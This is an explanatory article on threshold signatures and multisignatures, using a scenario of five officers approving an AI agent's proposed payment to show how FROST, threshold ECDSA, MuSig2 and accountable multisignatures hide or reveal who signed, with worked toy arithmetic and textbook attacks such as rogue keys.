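# Threshold signatures and multisignatures: can a joint approval be traced to the individuals who gave it?

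## How do several people sign one decision?

Threshold signatures and multisignatures are cryptographic methods that let a group of people jointly approve something and produce a proof that outsiders can check. Organisations use them to authorise payments, guard cryptocurrency, and run web servers whose secret keys should not sit on one machine. A multisignature can show which members of the group approved, while a threshold signature, in its usual form, shows only that enough of them did. This difference matters most when an action turns out to be a mistake or a fraud and somebody wants to know who approved it.

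Suppose a company has an AI agent that handles part of its purchasing by comparing suppliers, drafting orders and preparing payments. The agent cannot send large sums by itself, so when it proposes paying a supplier $2 million, three of five named officers (Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eve) must approve before the company's bank will release the money. Ana, Ben and Chloe approve. If the payment later looks fraudulent, how much an investigator can learn about those approvals depends on the kind of signature the officers left and what other records the company kept.

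### Keys and signatures

A digital signature requires a pair of keys. The private key is a very large number that its owner keeps secret. The public key is mathematically related to the private key, and the owner can share it with anyone. Nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public key with today's computers, though a large quantum computer could do it for the algorithms in common use.

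The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, sets out the usual steps. To sign the payment order, Ana's software runs it through a hash function, which condenses a text of any length into a short digest of fixed length. Finding two different texts with the same digest is infeasible. The software then feeds the digest and Ana's private key into the signing algorithm, which produces a string of bits, the signature. The bank receives the order and the signature, computes the digest itself, and runs a check that uses Ana's public key and returns yes or no. If someone has changed the amount to $3 million since Ana signed, the digest will be different and the check will fail. The check doesn't use the private key, so anyone can run it.

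A "yes" means that someone with access to a particular private key signed exactly this order. For anything more, the bank needs assurances from elsewhere. As NIST points out, anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message, and claim that the signatory was the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, a statement by a trusted party that binds a name to a public key. The bank also needs assurance that Ana has the matching private key, because otherwise a cheat could register someone else's public key under his own name and claim that person's messages as his own. If an outside firm generated Ana's keys for her, that firm knows her private key and could sign as Ana, and under the standard the company has to trust the firm not to.

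With these assurances in place, the bank can show Ana's signature to a third party as evidence that she made it. The standard calls this non-repudiation, since a signatory "cannot easily repudiate the signature at a later time". Ana can still deny approving the order by saying that malware on her laptop used the key, that her assistant knew the password, or that her screen showed a different order from the one her device signed. The standard's definition of a signatory covers a person, an organisation, a device or a process, so the purchasing agent could own a key pair and sign its own proposals, and the bank would check its signatures in the same way.

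A signature identifies a key. Linking that key to a willing, informed person requires other evidence, such as who had the signing device, what its screen showed, and what that person knew about the payment.

### Three of five

The company's rule is an example of t-of-n approval, in which any t of n key holders can sign together. Here t is three and n is five. The key holders who produce a particular signature are its quorum, and five officers can form ten different quorums of three. The rule prevents a thief with two officers' keys from paying himself, and it lets the company make payments while two officers are on holiday. Changing the threshold strengthens one of these protections and weakens the other. If all five officers had to sign, a thief would need every key, but a single lost phone would block all payments.

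One way to build such a rule is to split a single key. The company has one public key, which the bank knows, but no officer holds the matching private key. Each officer holds a key share, a piece of the private key made so that any three pieces are enough to sign but two are useless. To approve the $2 million, Ana, Ben and Chloe each use their share to compute a partial signature. A party called the combiner, which might be a server or one of the officers, assembles these into one signature.

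*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes this as a distributed computation that imitates the ordinary signing algorithm "without combining the private/secret key in any single place". When one machine holds the whole key, a thief who breaks into it can forge signatures, and nobody can sign if it fails. The main attraction of splitting the key is that it removes this single point of failure without requiring the bank to do anything. The finished signature can have the same form as one made by a single key holder, so it can serve as a drop-in replacement that existing software can verify (NIST, *Notes on Threshold EdDSA/Schnorr Signatures*, 2022). The bank's software may not detect that several people were involved. Two well-known examples are FROST, which produces Schnorr signatures, and threshold ECDSA, which produces signatures for ECDSA,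 one of the algorithms in NIST's standard.

The other way is to give each officer their own key pair. The company's public key is then the list of all five public keys, and the bank accepts an order if it carries valid signatures under three different keys on the list. Boneh and Komlo call this the trivial scheme in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* and note that it is widely used, for instance in Bitcoin's "multisig" transactions. Micali, Ohta and Reyzin (2001) observe in *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* that people have always done the same on paper, where everyone who agrees signs at the bottom of the document. Three signatures take three times the space of one and about three times the work to check, though cryptographers have since found multisignatures that stay much smaller and still show who signed.

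Authors have long used "multisignature" and "threshold signature" inconsistently. Micali and colleagues complained about this in 2001, and Boneh and Komlo use "threshold signature" for both of the forms above, but they define the properties of each form exactly. A private threshold signature reveals nothing about which quorum made it or about the threshold t, even to an attacker who has seen a series of signatures on messages he chose. An accountable threshold signature reveals all t signers, and no quorum can feasibly frame another by producing a signature that blames people who did not sign. It is closely related to what Micali and colleagues call an accountable-subgroup multisignature, in which any subgroup can sign and the verifier decides whether that subgroup was sufficient. These last two are identifiable multisignatures, meaning that anyone can tell from the signature who signed.

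Blockchain Commons' *FROST vs MuSig2*, a tutorial for software developers, describes the signers in FROST as "deniable" and those in MuSig2, a compact multisignature protocol, as "accountable".

Suppose that the company uses FROST and that Dev, who did not sign, wants to work out who did. He knows that three approvals are required and that he was not in the quorum. That leaves four possible quorums drawn from his four colleagues, and each colleague belongs to three of them. The signature doesn't help him narrow this down, so any one colleague can still deny having signed. An outsider knows less than Dev, and may not even know the three-approval rule. As the tutorial notes, the secret can still come out if participants conspire to reveal it.

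### Who wants the signers hidden, and who wants them named

Boneh and Komlo give one case for each property. In the first, an organisation runs a web server. When a browser connects, the server proves that it is the real site by signing part of the exchange, called a TLS handshake, with a secret key. To protect the key, the organisation splits it among n machines, of which t must cooperate in every handshake. The organisation has good reason to want a private signature. If outsiders could read t from the signature, an attacker would know how many machines to break into to forge one. If they could read the quorum, they would learn which machines were online. Outsiders also ordinarily have no use for knowing which machines helped with a given handshake.

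The second case is a bank transfer that three of five executives must authorise. If the transfer is fraudulent, the bank wants to know who approved it, and an accountable signature identifies the three. The purchasing example is similar, so the company may also want signatures that identify the officers.

It is less obvious if the company keeps its money on a blockchain, a public ledger that includes the signature on every transfer. In this situation, which Boneh and Komlo also consider, an accountable signature reveals the threshold and the signers to everyone. A private signature leaves the trustees who control the money unaccountable for what they sign. A company might reasonably dislike both, because publishing which keys move $2 million shows thieves which keys to target, while hiding this from everyone also hides it from the company's auditors.

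### What "accountability" can mean

Cryptographers call a signature accountable if it reveals which keys took part. People who call for accountability after a bad payment usually want more than this, and they do not all want the same thing. *Accountability in Computing* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2020) surveyed the term across several disciplines and found no universally accepted definition. Much of the confusion appears in a two-sentence entry in NIST's glossary, which defines accountability as the goal that an entity's actions "be traced uniquely to that entity" and then lists purposes that such tracing supports, including deterrence, recovery after the event, and legal action. It helps to separate three purposes, because a signature can serve one and fail the others.

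Auditing means reconstructing what happened: what the agent proposed, which documents it relied on, when the approvals came in, and whether the order that reached the bank matched the one on the officers' screens. Feigenbaum and colleagues arrange notions of accountability along a timeline that runs from prevention through violation, detection, evidence, and judgment or blame to punishment. Auditing covers the middle of that timeline. It can sometimes be done without knowing who signed. If the agent misread an invoice and added a zero, for example, auditors can find the cause in its logs.

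Holding a person responsible for a decision requires a name, but a name is not enough. Suppose the signature identifies Ana, Ben and Chloe. Ana secretly owns the supplier. Ben spent an hour checking the agent's summary, which left out the one fact that would have alarmed him. Chloe approved after four seconds. Few people would blame the three officers equally, even though their signatures are equally valid.

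*Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, by Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, compares two definitions of accountability. The political scientists Grant and Keohane describe it as the right of some actors to hold others to standards, judge them, and impose sanctions. The computer scientist Butler Lampson describes it as an ability to hold someone responsible. If the officers used a private threshold signature, the company's board keeps its right to discipline whoever approved the fraud but can't identify them from the signature alone.

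Whether the signers' names matter also depends on who is asking. In an example from the 2020 survey, Jane pays in a shop with her neighbour Mary's credit card. Once the card issuer approves the purchase, it owes the merchant the money whatever Jane and Mary later say to each other, so the merchant doesn't need to know who was holding the card. Similarly, the company's bank needs only proof that the company approved the payment, which a private signature provides, while the board needs to know who signed.

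Deterrence means discouraging a corrupt agreement before anyone makes it. It depends on what the officers expect to happen to them, and does not strictly require anyone to identify the culprit. Feigenbaum and colleagues favour a definition in which an entity is accountable under a policy if, whenever it breaks the policy, there is some positive probability that it is or could be punished, even if nobody ever learns who broke it. The company could, for example, cancel all five officers' bonuses after any fraudulent payment. According to the 2020 survey, such collective punishment may deter, but it does not match most people's intuitive idea of accountability, since Dev and Eve would lose their bonuses over something they had no part in. Some theorists would reserve the word "accountability" for arrangements in which a person has to explain himself to someone else, and would call the rest deterrence.

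Naming the signers does not guarantee deterrence, because an officer who expects nobody ever to look at the signature has little to fear from it. Still, Micali and colleagues think that anonymity is dangerous in a company. They argue that if senior officers could enrich themselves by signing away corporate assets "with a mathematical guarantee of anonymity", such deals would become more frequent than desirable. This is plausible, but they use it to motivate their scheme and give no evidence about how officers behave. The guarantee also covers only the signature. Emails, server logs and payment records may still identify the officers, and an officer considering a bribe would presumably take those into account.

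## Why does a threshold signature hide who signed?

The anonymity that worried Micali and colleagues arises because every quorum computes a signature under the same key, and the differences between the officers' key shares cancel out in the arithmetic. This can be checked by hand with small numbers.

### Splitting a key

In 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret using the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. Suppose for now that only Ana, Ben and Chloe hold shares and that any two of them can sign. The private key is 7. Arithmetic is modulo 11, which means we keep only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2 and −4 becomes 7.

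A trusted dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The key is 7, the line's value at x = 0. Ana receives the value at 1, which is 10. Ben receives the value at 2, which is 13, or 2 modulo 11. Chloe receives the value at 3, which is 16, or 5 modulo 11.

Ana can't learn anything about the key from her share. A key of 4 with a slope of 6 would give her the same share, and so would a key of 0 with a slope of 10. Each of the eleven possible keys has exactly one slope that would give her this share.

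Two officers together can find the line's value at 0 by a method called Lagrange interpolation. They multiply each share by a coefficient, λ, and add the results. For an officer at position i whose partner is at position j, the coefficient is j/(j − i), so it depends on who the two officers are but not on their shares. (Dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 leaves a remainder of 1.)

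- Ana and Ben have coefficients 2 and −1, and 2·10 − 1·2 = 18, which is 7.
- Ana and Chloe have coefficients 7 and 5, and 7·10 + 5·5 = 95, which is 7.
- Ben and Chloe have coefficients 3 and −2, and 3·2 − 2·5 = −4, which is 7.

The company's real rule requires three of its five officers, so a dealer would use a parabola, which three points determine. In general, a t-of-n rule needs a polynomial of degree t − 1.

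### From key shares to a signature

Ana and Ben shouldn't recover the key, because whoever saw it could sign alone from then on. Schnorr signatures let them sign together without recovering it.

An ordinary Schnorr signer with private key s draws a random one-time number r, called a nonce. She computes a commitment to it, R = g^r, where g is a fixed public number. Computing such powers is easy, but at realistic sizes nobody knows a practical way to recover r from R. She hashes R, the public key Y = g^s and the message to get a number c, called the challenge. Her response is z = r + c·s, and the signature is the pair (R, z). The verifier recomputes c and checks that g^z = R·Y^c.

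In the small example, g is 2 and its powers are taken modulo 23. They repeat every eleven steps, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. The public key is 2^7, which is 13. If r is 5, then R is 2^5, which is 9. If the hash gives c = 3, then z = 5 + 3·7 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11. The verifier finds that 2^4 and 9·13^3 are both 16 modulo 23 and accepts.

Two officers can each compute part of the response because the response is a sum and the key is a sum of weighted shares. Officer i draws a nonce rᵢ and computes zᵢ = rᵢ + c·λᵢ·sᵢ, where sᵢ is that officer's key share and λᵢ is its weight. Suppose that in each pair the first officer draws the nonce 2 and the second draws 3.

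| Pair | Weighted key shares | Partial signatures | Sum modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 9 and 9 | 7 and 8 | 4 |
| Ana and Chloe | 4 and 3 | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| Ben and Chloe | 6 and 1 | 9 and 6 | 4 |

The partial signatures differ from pair to pair, but the sum is always 4.

I fixed the nonces here to make the sums match, whereas real officers draw them at random.

If both officers draw uniformly from 0 to 10, the total r is also uniform whichever pair is signing, so a total of 5 is equally likely for every pair. The rest of the signature depends only on r, the key and the message. Each pair therefore produces each of the eleven possible signatures on this message with probability 1/11, and seeing one reveals nothing about which pair made it.

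Seizing the officers' key shares afterwards wouldn't reveal who signed, because any pair could have split the total of 5 into two nonces in eleven ways, all of which fit the signature. More computing power wouldn't reveal it either. A quantum computer that could work out the private key from the public key could forge new signatures, but it couldn't tell from an old signature which officers had made it. The threshold is hidden too, since neither the signature nor the public key depends on the degree of the polynomial.

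### FROST, step by step

The small scheme has a security flaw when officers sign several things at once. *FROST* (Komlo and Goldberg, 2020) fixes this flaw while keeping the number of messages low. It requires the result to be indistinguishable from an ordinary Schnorr signature, partly to prevent privacy leaks. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) is the specification that developers now use. It was published as RFC 9591, which is a research group's consensus document and not a formal internet standard.

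The officers first need key shares. RFC 9591 doesn't prescribe a way to create them. Its appendix describes a trusted dealer, but a dealer knows the whole key and could sign without any officer. Komlo and Goldberg instead have all five officers act as dealers. Each officer's device draws its own random parabola, sends each colleague a different point on it, and publishes commitments that let the colleagues check their points. The device also proves that it knows its own secret contribution, which stops a dishonest officer from choosing a contribution that cancels out everyone else's. Each officer adds up the five points for his or her position to get a key share. The private key is the sum of the five secret contributions, but nobody ever computes it.

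The group can use the published commitments to calculate its public key Y and a public verification share for each officer, Yᵢ = g^sᵢ. A verification share works like a public key for one key share. In the small example, Ana's is 2^10, which is 12 modulo 23.

If a participant sends bad points during key generation, FROST stops and leaves the group to investigate. *Identifiable Cheating Entity Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (ICE FROST) Signature Protocol* (González, Ratoanina and colleagues, 2021) adds a way to identify the cheater and continue without that participant.

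Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe approve the $2 million payment. In the first round, each of their devices draws two secret nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the commitments Dᵢ = g^dᵢ and Eᵢ = g^eᵢ to the combiner. The devices must never reuse these nonces, because that can expose a key share.

In the second round, the combiner sends the three officers the payment order and a list of everyone's commitments, labelled with the officers' identifiers. Each device checks the list and should check that the order is one its owner is willing to sign. It then hashes the group's public key, the order, the list and an officer's identifier to get that officer's binding factor, ρᵢ. The officer's nonce for this signature is dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ, and the matching commitment is Rᵢ = Dᵢ·Eᵢ^ρᵢ. Multiplying the three commitments together gives R, and hashing R with the public key and the order gives the challenge c. The device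 returns the signature share

zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c.

This is the formula from the small example with a two-part nonce. The second part defeats an attack that Komlo and Goldberg credit to Drijvers and colleagues. In that attack, a dishonest signer opens many signing sessions at once and waits to see the honest signers' commitments before choosing his own. He can then arrange the challenges so that the honest responses add up to a valid signature on a message the honest signers never approved. Binding factors make each session's nonces depend on its message, signers and commitments, so the attacker can't combine responses from different sessions this way.

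The officers' identifiers go into the binding factors, but these affect only the nonce, and the total nonce R looks random to anyone who doesn't have the commitments. Someone who kept the list of commitments could recompute R and see that it matches the signature.

The combiner can test each signature share by checking that

g^zᵢ = Rᵢ·Yᵢ^(c·λᵢ).

When Ana signs with Ben in the small example, her share is 7 and her nonce commitment is 2^2, or 4. The left side, 2^7, and the right side, 4·12^6, both equal 13. If Ana had sent 8, the left side would have been 3 and the combiner would have known her share was wrong.

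Finally, the combiner adds the three shares to get z and publishes (R, z), which is the same size however many officers sign. In Komlo and Goldberg's version, the combiner tests every share before adding them. RFC 9591 allows the combiner to add the shares first, check the finished signature, and test individual shares only if that check fails, which takes less computation. This is enough for the bank, but anyone who keeps the shares as evidence could be keeping invalid ones. For example, Ana and Ben could agree to send 8 and 7 instead of 7 and 8. The total would be the same and the signature would be valid, but neither share would pass its own test.

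### What the combiner learns

The bank sees the payment order, the company's public key, and the pair (R, z). The combiner also sees which officers took part and each one's commitments and signature share. It knows all five verification shares, so it can match a valid signature share to a particular officer's key share. It does not learn the key shares or the nonces.

According to Komlo and Goldberg, a malicious combiner can block signatures and falsely report misbehavior, but it can't learn the private key or get the group to sign an improper message. Their security proof covers an attacker who runs the combiner and controls up to t − 1 signers, which would be two officers here.

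Besides the combiner, Ana, Ben and Chloe each know the quorum, because they all receive the list of commitments. Connolly and colleagues say that the network connections need authentication if the group wants to identify misbehaving signers, but don't need to be confidential. That is reasonable for preventing forgery, since the messages reveal no secret keys, but an eavesdropper on an unencrypted connection could read the officers' identifiers. A company that wants to hide its quorums has to encrypt this traffic.

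### Why threshold ECDSA is harder

ECDSA signatures hide the quorum for the same reason. An ECDSA signer draws a nonce k, computes R = g^k, and takes a number u from R. The signature consists of u and (h + u·s)/k, where h is the digest of the message and s is the private key. Every quorum that jointly computes a signature with a random k produces the same distribution of signatures.

Dividing by k is difficult because no officer may know k. Anyone who knows it can work out the private key from the signature. *Threshold ECDSA in Two Rounds* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that Schnorr signers only have to add weighted secrets, while ECDSA signers have to multiply and invert secrets that none of them knows in full.

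Multiplication is awkward because it mixes the officers' secrets. Suppose that Ana and Ben each hold part of k and part of a second random number, γ. The product k·γ expands into four terms:

(k_A + k_B)(γ_A + γ_B) = k_A·γ_A + k_B·γ_B + k_A·γ_B + k_B·γ_A.

Ana can compute the first term alone and Ben can compute the second. Each of the other two terms multiplies a secret of Ana's by a secret of Ben's, and neither officer can safely reveal theirs to the other. For each of these terms, they have to run a two-party protocol that gives them one random-looking number each, and the two numbers add up to the product. In a larger quorum, every pair of officers has to do this.

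*Threshold ECDSA in Three Rounds* (Doerner, Kondi and colleagues, 2023) describes a protocol, usually called DKLs, built from multiplications of this kind. In the first round, the signers commit to their parts of the nonce and start the multiplications. In the second, they finish the multiplications and reveal R. In the third, each signer sends a piece of γ·(h + u·s) and a piece of γ·k. The combiner adds up each set of pieces and divides the first total by the second, which cancels γ and leaves an ordinary ECDSA signature.

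FROST needs two rounds. For threshold ECDSA with any choice of threshold, Lyu and colleagues count eight rounds in the earliest practical protocols, four or seven in CGGMP, three in DKLs, and two in their own. Researchers are still developing three-round designs. In *Three-Round (Robust) Threshold ECDSA from Threshold CL Encryption*, Jiang, Tang and Xue (2026) propose one intended to reduce the data each signer sends.

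CGGMP can identify a signer who makes the protocol fail. DKLs and the two-round protocol take fewer rounds but can't do this, and a version of DKLs that can takes seven rounds. Software may also omit a feature that the original paper describes. For example, Dfns' *CGGMP21 In Rust At Last* announces an implementation of four-round CGGMP that does not identify who caused a failure.

### Identifying whoever blocked a signature

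Cryptographers call this feature identifiable abort. Kondi and Ravi define it in *Separating Broadcast from Cheater Identification* as a guarantee that, if honest participants don't get their result, they learn the identity of at least one corrupt participant responsible. It is useful because one bad share spoils a FROST signature. A company that runs all its own signing machines may care more about finding the compromised one than about getting that particular signature.

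Suppose that Ana, Ben and Dev try to sign the $2 million payment and Dev's device sends a bad share. The combiner tests the shares, identifies Dev, and tries again with Chloe in his place. This time all three shares are valid and the payment goes through. If the payment later turns out to be a fraud, identifiable abort will have identified only Dev, who did not approve it.

Identifiable abort is designed to identify participants who misbehave, which in this literature means breaking the rules of the protocol. Three officers who approve a fraudulent payment with correctly computed shares haven't broken any. The combiner could use the same test to record who approved a payment, since it sees the shares whether the attempt succeeds or fails. But identifiable abort guarantees identification only after a failure, so a company that buys a system with this feature may still be unable to identify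 approvers.

Connolly and colleagues note that when a signature fails, FROST can identify someone who sent an invalid share but has no mechanism for identifying someone who refused to take part. The application has to detect a refusal itself, and it may not be able to tell an officer who refuses because they suspect fraud from one whose phone has died.

It is also hard to prove that a signer stayed silent. If Ben says he never received Ana's message, either Ana didn't send it or Ben is lying, and nobody else can tell which. The usual solution is a broadcast channel, which delivers the same messages to everyone, so they all know when one is missing. Kondi and Ravi point out that this channel can use more resources than any other part of a system. Using the combiner as the channel takes fewer resources, but a malicious combiner could drop Ana's messages and make her look unresponsive.

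Kondi and Ravi show that participants can prove cheating to an outside auditor without a broadcast channel, as long as most of them are honest. Each participant signs and forwards the message they received, or signs a statement that nothing arrived. If at most two of five participants are corrupt, three such statements prove that the sender failed to respond, because at least one came from an honest participant.

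They also prove that this is impossible without an honest majority if participants can only send messages directly to one another. A corrupt majority could sign false statements about an honest sender. If all five officers took part in such a protocol, any three who conspired could approve a fraudulent payment and also "prove" that Dev had never responded.

### How honest signers can end up accused

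FROST can also run without a combiner if the officers send their commitments and signature shares directly to one another. A dishonest officer can then make honest colleagues appear to be cheating.

*Glacius*, by Bacho, Das and colleagues, demonstrates the problem on Frost3, a slightly simplified version of FROST. Suppose Ana and Ben are honest and Chloe is not. Chloe sends one set of nonce commitments to Ana and a different set to Ben. Each hashes the list they received, so they get different binding factors and different challenges. Ben computes his share correctly from his list, but it fails Ana's test because she checks it against hers. Ana's share fails Ben's test for the same reason. Chloe can send each of them a share that fits the list they have, so hers pass both tests, and Ana and Ben blame each other.

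CertiK's *Threshold Cryptography II* (2025), a blog post by a firm that audits blockchain software, describes an arguably worse case with four participants. The cheat sends one version of his commitments to two honest participants and another version to the third. The two then agree that the third has sent a bad share, and the cheat can join the accusation. Depending on what the software does next, the group may expel an honest member. CertiK presents this as a potential problem in some implementations and doesn't report an attack.

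The attack makes its victims look as though they blocked a payment. It doesn't forge a signature or make anyone appear to have approved a payment. It doesn't work if an honest combiner collects the commitments and sends everyone the same list, but a dishonest combiner can itself make false accusations.

CertiK suggests an extra round in which participants compare the commitments they received and stop if any differ. This prevents the mistaken accusation, but it doesn't by itself show who caused the difference, since Chloe could deny sending one of the versions. Bacho and colleagues have every participant sign each protocol message with a separate personal key. After a failure, the participants pool the messages they received, and two conflicting commitments signed by Chloe show that she cheated. Until somebody has compared the messages, a log entry that records an invalid share from Ben is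 weak grounds for removing him.

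## How does a multisignature show who signed?

FROST gives the bank a signature that any three of the five officers could have made. If the approvers instead sign separately with their own keys, as in Bitcoin's multisig, the bank can see whose keys they used.

*Compact Multi-signatures for Smaller Blockchains* (Boneh, Drijvers and Neven, 2018) describes a multisig address as a hash of n public keys and a threshold t. To spend the money at that address, the owners publish all n public keys followed by t valid signatures on the transaction. Anyone who reads the blockchain can then check which keys made the signatures.

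*Efficient Accountable Multisignatures* (Poelstra, 2015) gives an example of why it can matter who signed. When bitcoins are held in escrow, the escrow agent's involvement in moving them may have legal consequences. If any two of the buyer, the seller and the agent can sign, a private threshold signature doesn't show whether the agent was one of the two.

### What the signature has to prove

Micali and colleagues took listed signatures as their ideal and looked for a more efficient way to get the same properties. Cryptographers had been proposing multisignature schemes since 1983 without formally defining what a multisignature should guarantee, and several of the schemes turned out to be insecure.

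Their model requires both flexibility and accountability. The verifier decides which subgroups are sufficient, so the bank could enforce a more complicated rule than three of five, such as requiring either the CEO or three senior vice presidents. Accountability must not depend on a trusted third party, because if only a manager's computer could identify the signers, someone could escape accountability by destroying the computer.

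In the ideal version, each officer signs a pair (M, S), where M is the payment order and S is the list of everyone who will sign it. Ana's signature covers both "pay this supplier $2 million" and "the signers are Ana, Ben and Chloe". If Chloe changes her mind, Ana's and Ben's signatures are useless, and nobody can combine them with one from Dev. The officers have to agree on a new list and sign again.

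This is inconvenient, but it lets all the officers know who shares responsibility with them. Ana might approve a payment only because Ben, who is careful, is approving it too. According to Micali and colleagues, some attacks on earlier schemes gave a signer false information about the co-signers without forging anything. The list is trustworthy only because each officer signs it with a personal key, since officers who shared a single key could list anyone's name.

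It would be easier for each officer to sign the order alone and send the signature to a clerk (a "combiner" in other papers), who would assemble the signatures received. Micali and colleagues point out that a dishonest clerk could become a "guardian angel" for a favoured signer.

Suppose Dev wants the $2 million payment to go through but would rather not have his name on it. He sends the clerk his signature as a spare. If Ana, Ben and Chloe sign, the clerk has four signatures, needs three, and throws Dev's away. If Chloe refuses, the clerk uses Dev's. Dev has made the payment more likely, and his name appears only if the payment would have failed without him. When the clerk leaves Dev out, no one is framed, since Ana, Ben and Chloe did sign, but the multisignature doesn't show that Dev was also willing to sign.

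Signing the pair (M, S) makes this much harder. Dev can still offer to replace Chloe, but Ana and Ben would know, because they would have to sign a new list with his name on it. Micali and colleagues accept that both arrangements can be useful, but their own scheme fixes the list in advance.

They define security by describing what an attacker must be unable to do. The attacker controls every message on the network. He can take over any officer at any time and learn that officer's secrets, and he can ask the remaining honest officers to sign any order with any co-signers he chooses. He wins if he produces a valid signature on M by S when some honest officer in S never took part in signing that order with that list. A scheme is secure if an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning. Since the attacker can cut any connection, the definition doesn't guarantee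 that the officers will ever finish a signature.

### Merging three signatures into one

A list of signatures grows with the number of signers, but signers can add Schnorr signatures into one. As in the small example earlier, g is 2, powers are modulo 23, exponents are modulo 11, and the hash gives a challenge of 3. This time the officers' private keys are unrelated to each other.

| Officer | Private key | Public key | Nonce | Commitment | Response |
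|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Ben | 4 | 16 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Chloe | 6 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Together | | 4 | | 3 | 3 |

Each response is the officer's nonce plus 3 times the officer's private key. The bottom row shows the product of the public keys, the product of the commitments, and the sum of the responses. The joint signature consists of the commitment 3, the response 3, and the list "Ana, Ben, Chloe". The bank multiplies the public keys of the three listed officers to get the joint key, 4, then runs the ordinary Schnorr check, which passes because 2^3 and 3·4^3 are both 8 modulo 23.

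In FROST, every quorum's weighted shares add up to the same private key. In a multisignature, the officers' keys are unrelated, so each set of signers has its own joint key, which is why the signature can show who signed. If the combiner replaced Chloe's name with Dev's, the bank would compute a different joint key and, because the hash covers the list, a different challenge. At realistic sizes, the check would then fail.

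The list of signers can be very short. Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that a signature revealing the quorum must be long enough to distinguish all the possible quorums. The company has ten possible quorums, so four bits are enough to record which one signed.

### Rogue keys

This simple scheme has a serious flaw. Suppose Chloe is dishonest and waits to register her public key until Ana and Ben have published theirs, 8 and 16. Their product is 13 modulo 23, the modulus for all the arithmetic here. Chloe picks a secret number, 5, and computes 2^5, which is 9. She registers 9 divided by 13, which is 6, as her public key.

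When the bank multiplies the three public keys, Ana's and Ben's cancel out, leaving 13·6 = 9 modulo 23. Chloe knows the private key for 9, which is 5, so she can sign for all three officers alone. With a nonce of 1, her commitment is 2, and her response to the challenge 3 is 1 + 3·5 = 16, or 5 modulo 11. The bank finds that 2^5 and 2·9^3 are both 9 modulo 23 and releases the money.

In general, if Ana's and Ben's public keys are X_A and X_B, Chloe picks s and registers

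X_C = g^s·(X_A·X_B)^−1,

so that X_A·X_B·X_C = g^s.

This is a rogue-key attack. It gets around the three-officer rule and frames two innocent people. Chloe's name is on the signature too, but she appears to be only one of three officers who made a bad decision. Micali and colleagues trace the failures of several earlier multisignatures to this weakness.

One defence is for the registry to require everyone to prove that they know the private key for the public key they register. Chloe couldn't do this, because her private key would equal s minus the sum of Ana's and Ben's private keys, which she can't compute at realistic sizes. Boldyreva (2003), in *Threshold Signatures, Multisignatures and Blind Signatures Based on the Gap-Diffie-Hellman-Group Signature Scheme*, assumes such proofs and says that requiring them "is (or should be) the standard practice". Boneh, Drijvers and Neven think the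 requirement is hard to enforce and fits cryptocurrencies badly.

Micali and colleagues didn't want to rely on a registry. In their scheme, all five officers exchange public keys, prove they know their private keys by answering a single shared challenge, and check one another's proofs. Each officer then builds a Merkle tree from the public keys. The tree condenses the list of keys into one short hash, called the root, and provides a short proof that any given key is on the list. An officer's registered key includes the proof for that officer's entry. The bank checks that all the signers' keys lead to the same root. If they do and at least one signer is honest, the others must be using keys that passed the checks.

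Another defence is to give each public key an unpredictable weight. Nick, Ruffing and Seurin describe how this works in MuSig, a Schnorr multisignature by Maxwell and colleagues that built on an idea of Bellare and Neven. The weight a_i of each key is a hash of that key and the complete list of keys, and the joint key is

X = X_A^a_A · X_B^a_B · X_C^a_C.

If Chloe registers the same rogue key as before, the joint key becomes

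g^(s·a_C) · X_A^(a_A − a_C) · X_B^(a_B − a_C).

Ana's and Ben's keys now cancel only if all three weights happen to be equal. Chloe could look for a key that cancels the others' weighted keys, but any change to her key changes the list and therefore all the weights. The signers don't have to prove anything when they register their keys.

These defences don't automatically carry over to more elaborate schemes. In *Pairing-based Accountable Subgroup Multi-signatures with Verifiable Group Setup*, Ağırtaş and Yayla (2022) proposed a scheme in which the members set up the group by exchanging shares. They report in a later revision that the original setup let a dishonest member forge the signature of any subgroup of two or more members. In groups of at least three, this worked even if everyone had proved possession of their private keys. The revised setup requires a proof about every secret number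 used in sharing the keys.

### MuSig2

MuSig needed three rounds of messages. In the first, the signers committed to their nonces so that nobody could choose a nonce in response to the others. Several attempts to drop this round failed because they allowed the attack across parallel sessions that FROST's binding factors prevent. Nick, Ruffing and Seurin write in *MuSig2* that an attacker with 128 sessions open at once can forge a signature this way in about 2^39 operations, which ordinary hardware can manage.

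MuSig2 needs only two rounds because each signer sends at least two nonce commitments and a hash determines how to combine them, much as in FROST. The signers can exchange these commitments before they know what they will sign, so each officer has to send only one message once the purchasing agent proposes a payment.

The result is an ordinary Schnorr signature under the joint key. *MuSig2 for BIP340-compatible Multi-Signatures* (Nick, Ruffing and Jin, 2022), the specification for Bitcoin, lists as a privacy benefit that an observer can't distinguish a MuSig2 key from a single person's key.

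MuSig2 is usually described as accountable because everyone whose key went into the joint key has to sign. Someone who has Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's public keys can recompute the joint key, see that it matches, and conclude that all three signed. Anyone else sees a single unfamiliar key, so only people who know or can guess which keys to try can identify the signers. If the officers' individual keys are public, an outsider can compute the joint key of every plausible group and look for it on the blockchain.

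The company's rule is three of five, so it needs an extra step. The officers can compute a separate joint key for each of the ten possible quorums, put all ten in a Merkle tree, and use the root as the company's public key. When Ana, Ben and Chloe sign, they also reveal their joint key and prove that it is in the tree. This works well for five officers, but Poelstra calls it prohibitive for a 15-of-30 rule, which has about 155 million quorums. He sketched a scheme with far fewer keys, but his draft has no security proof.

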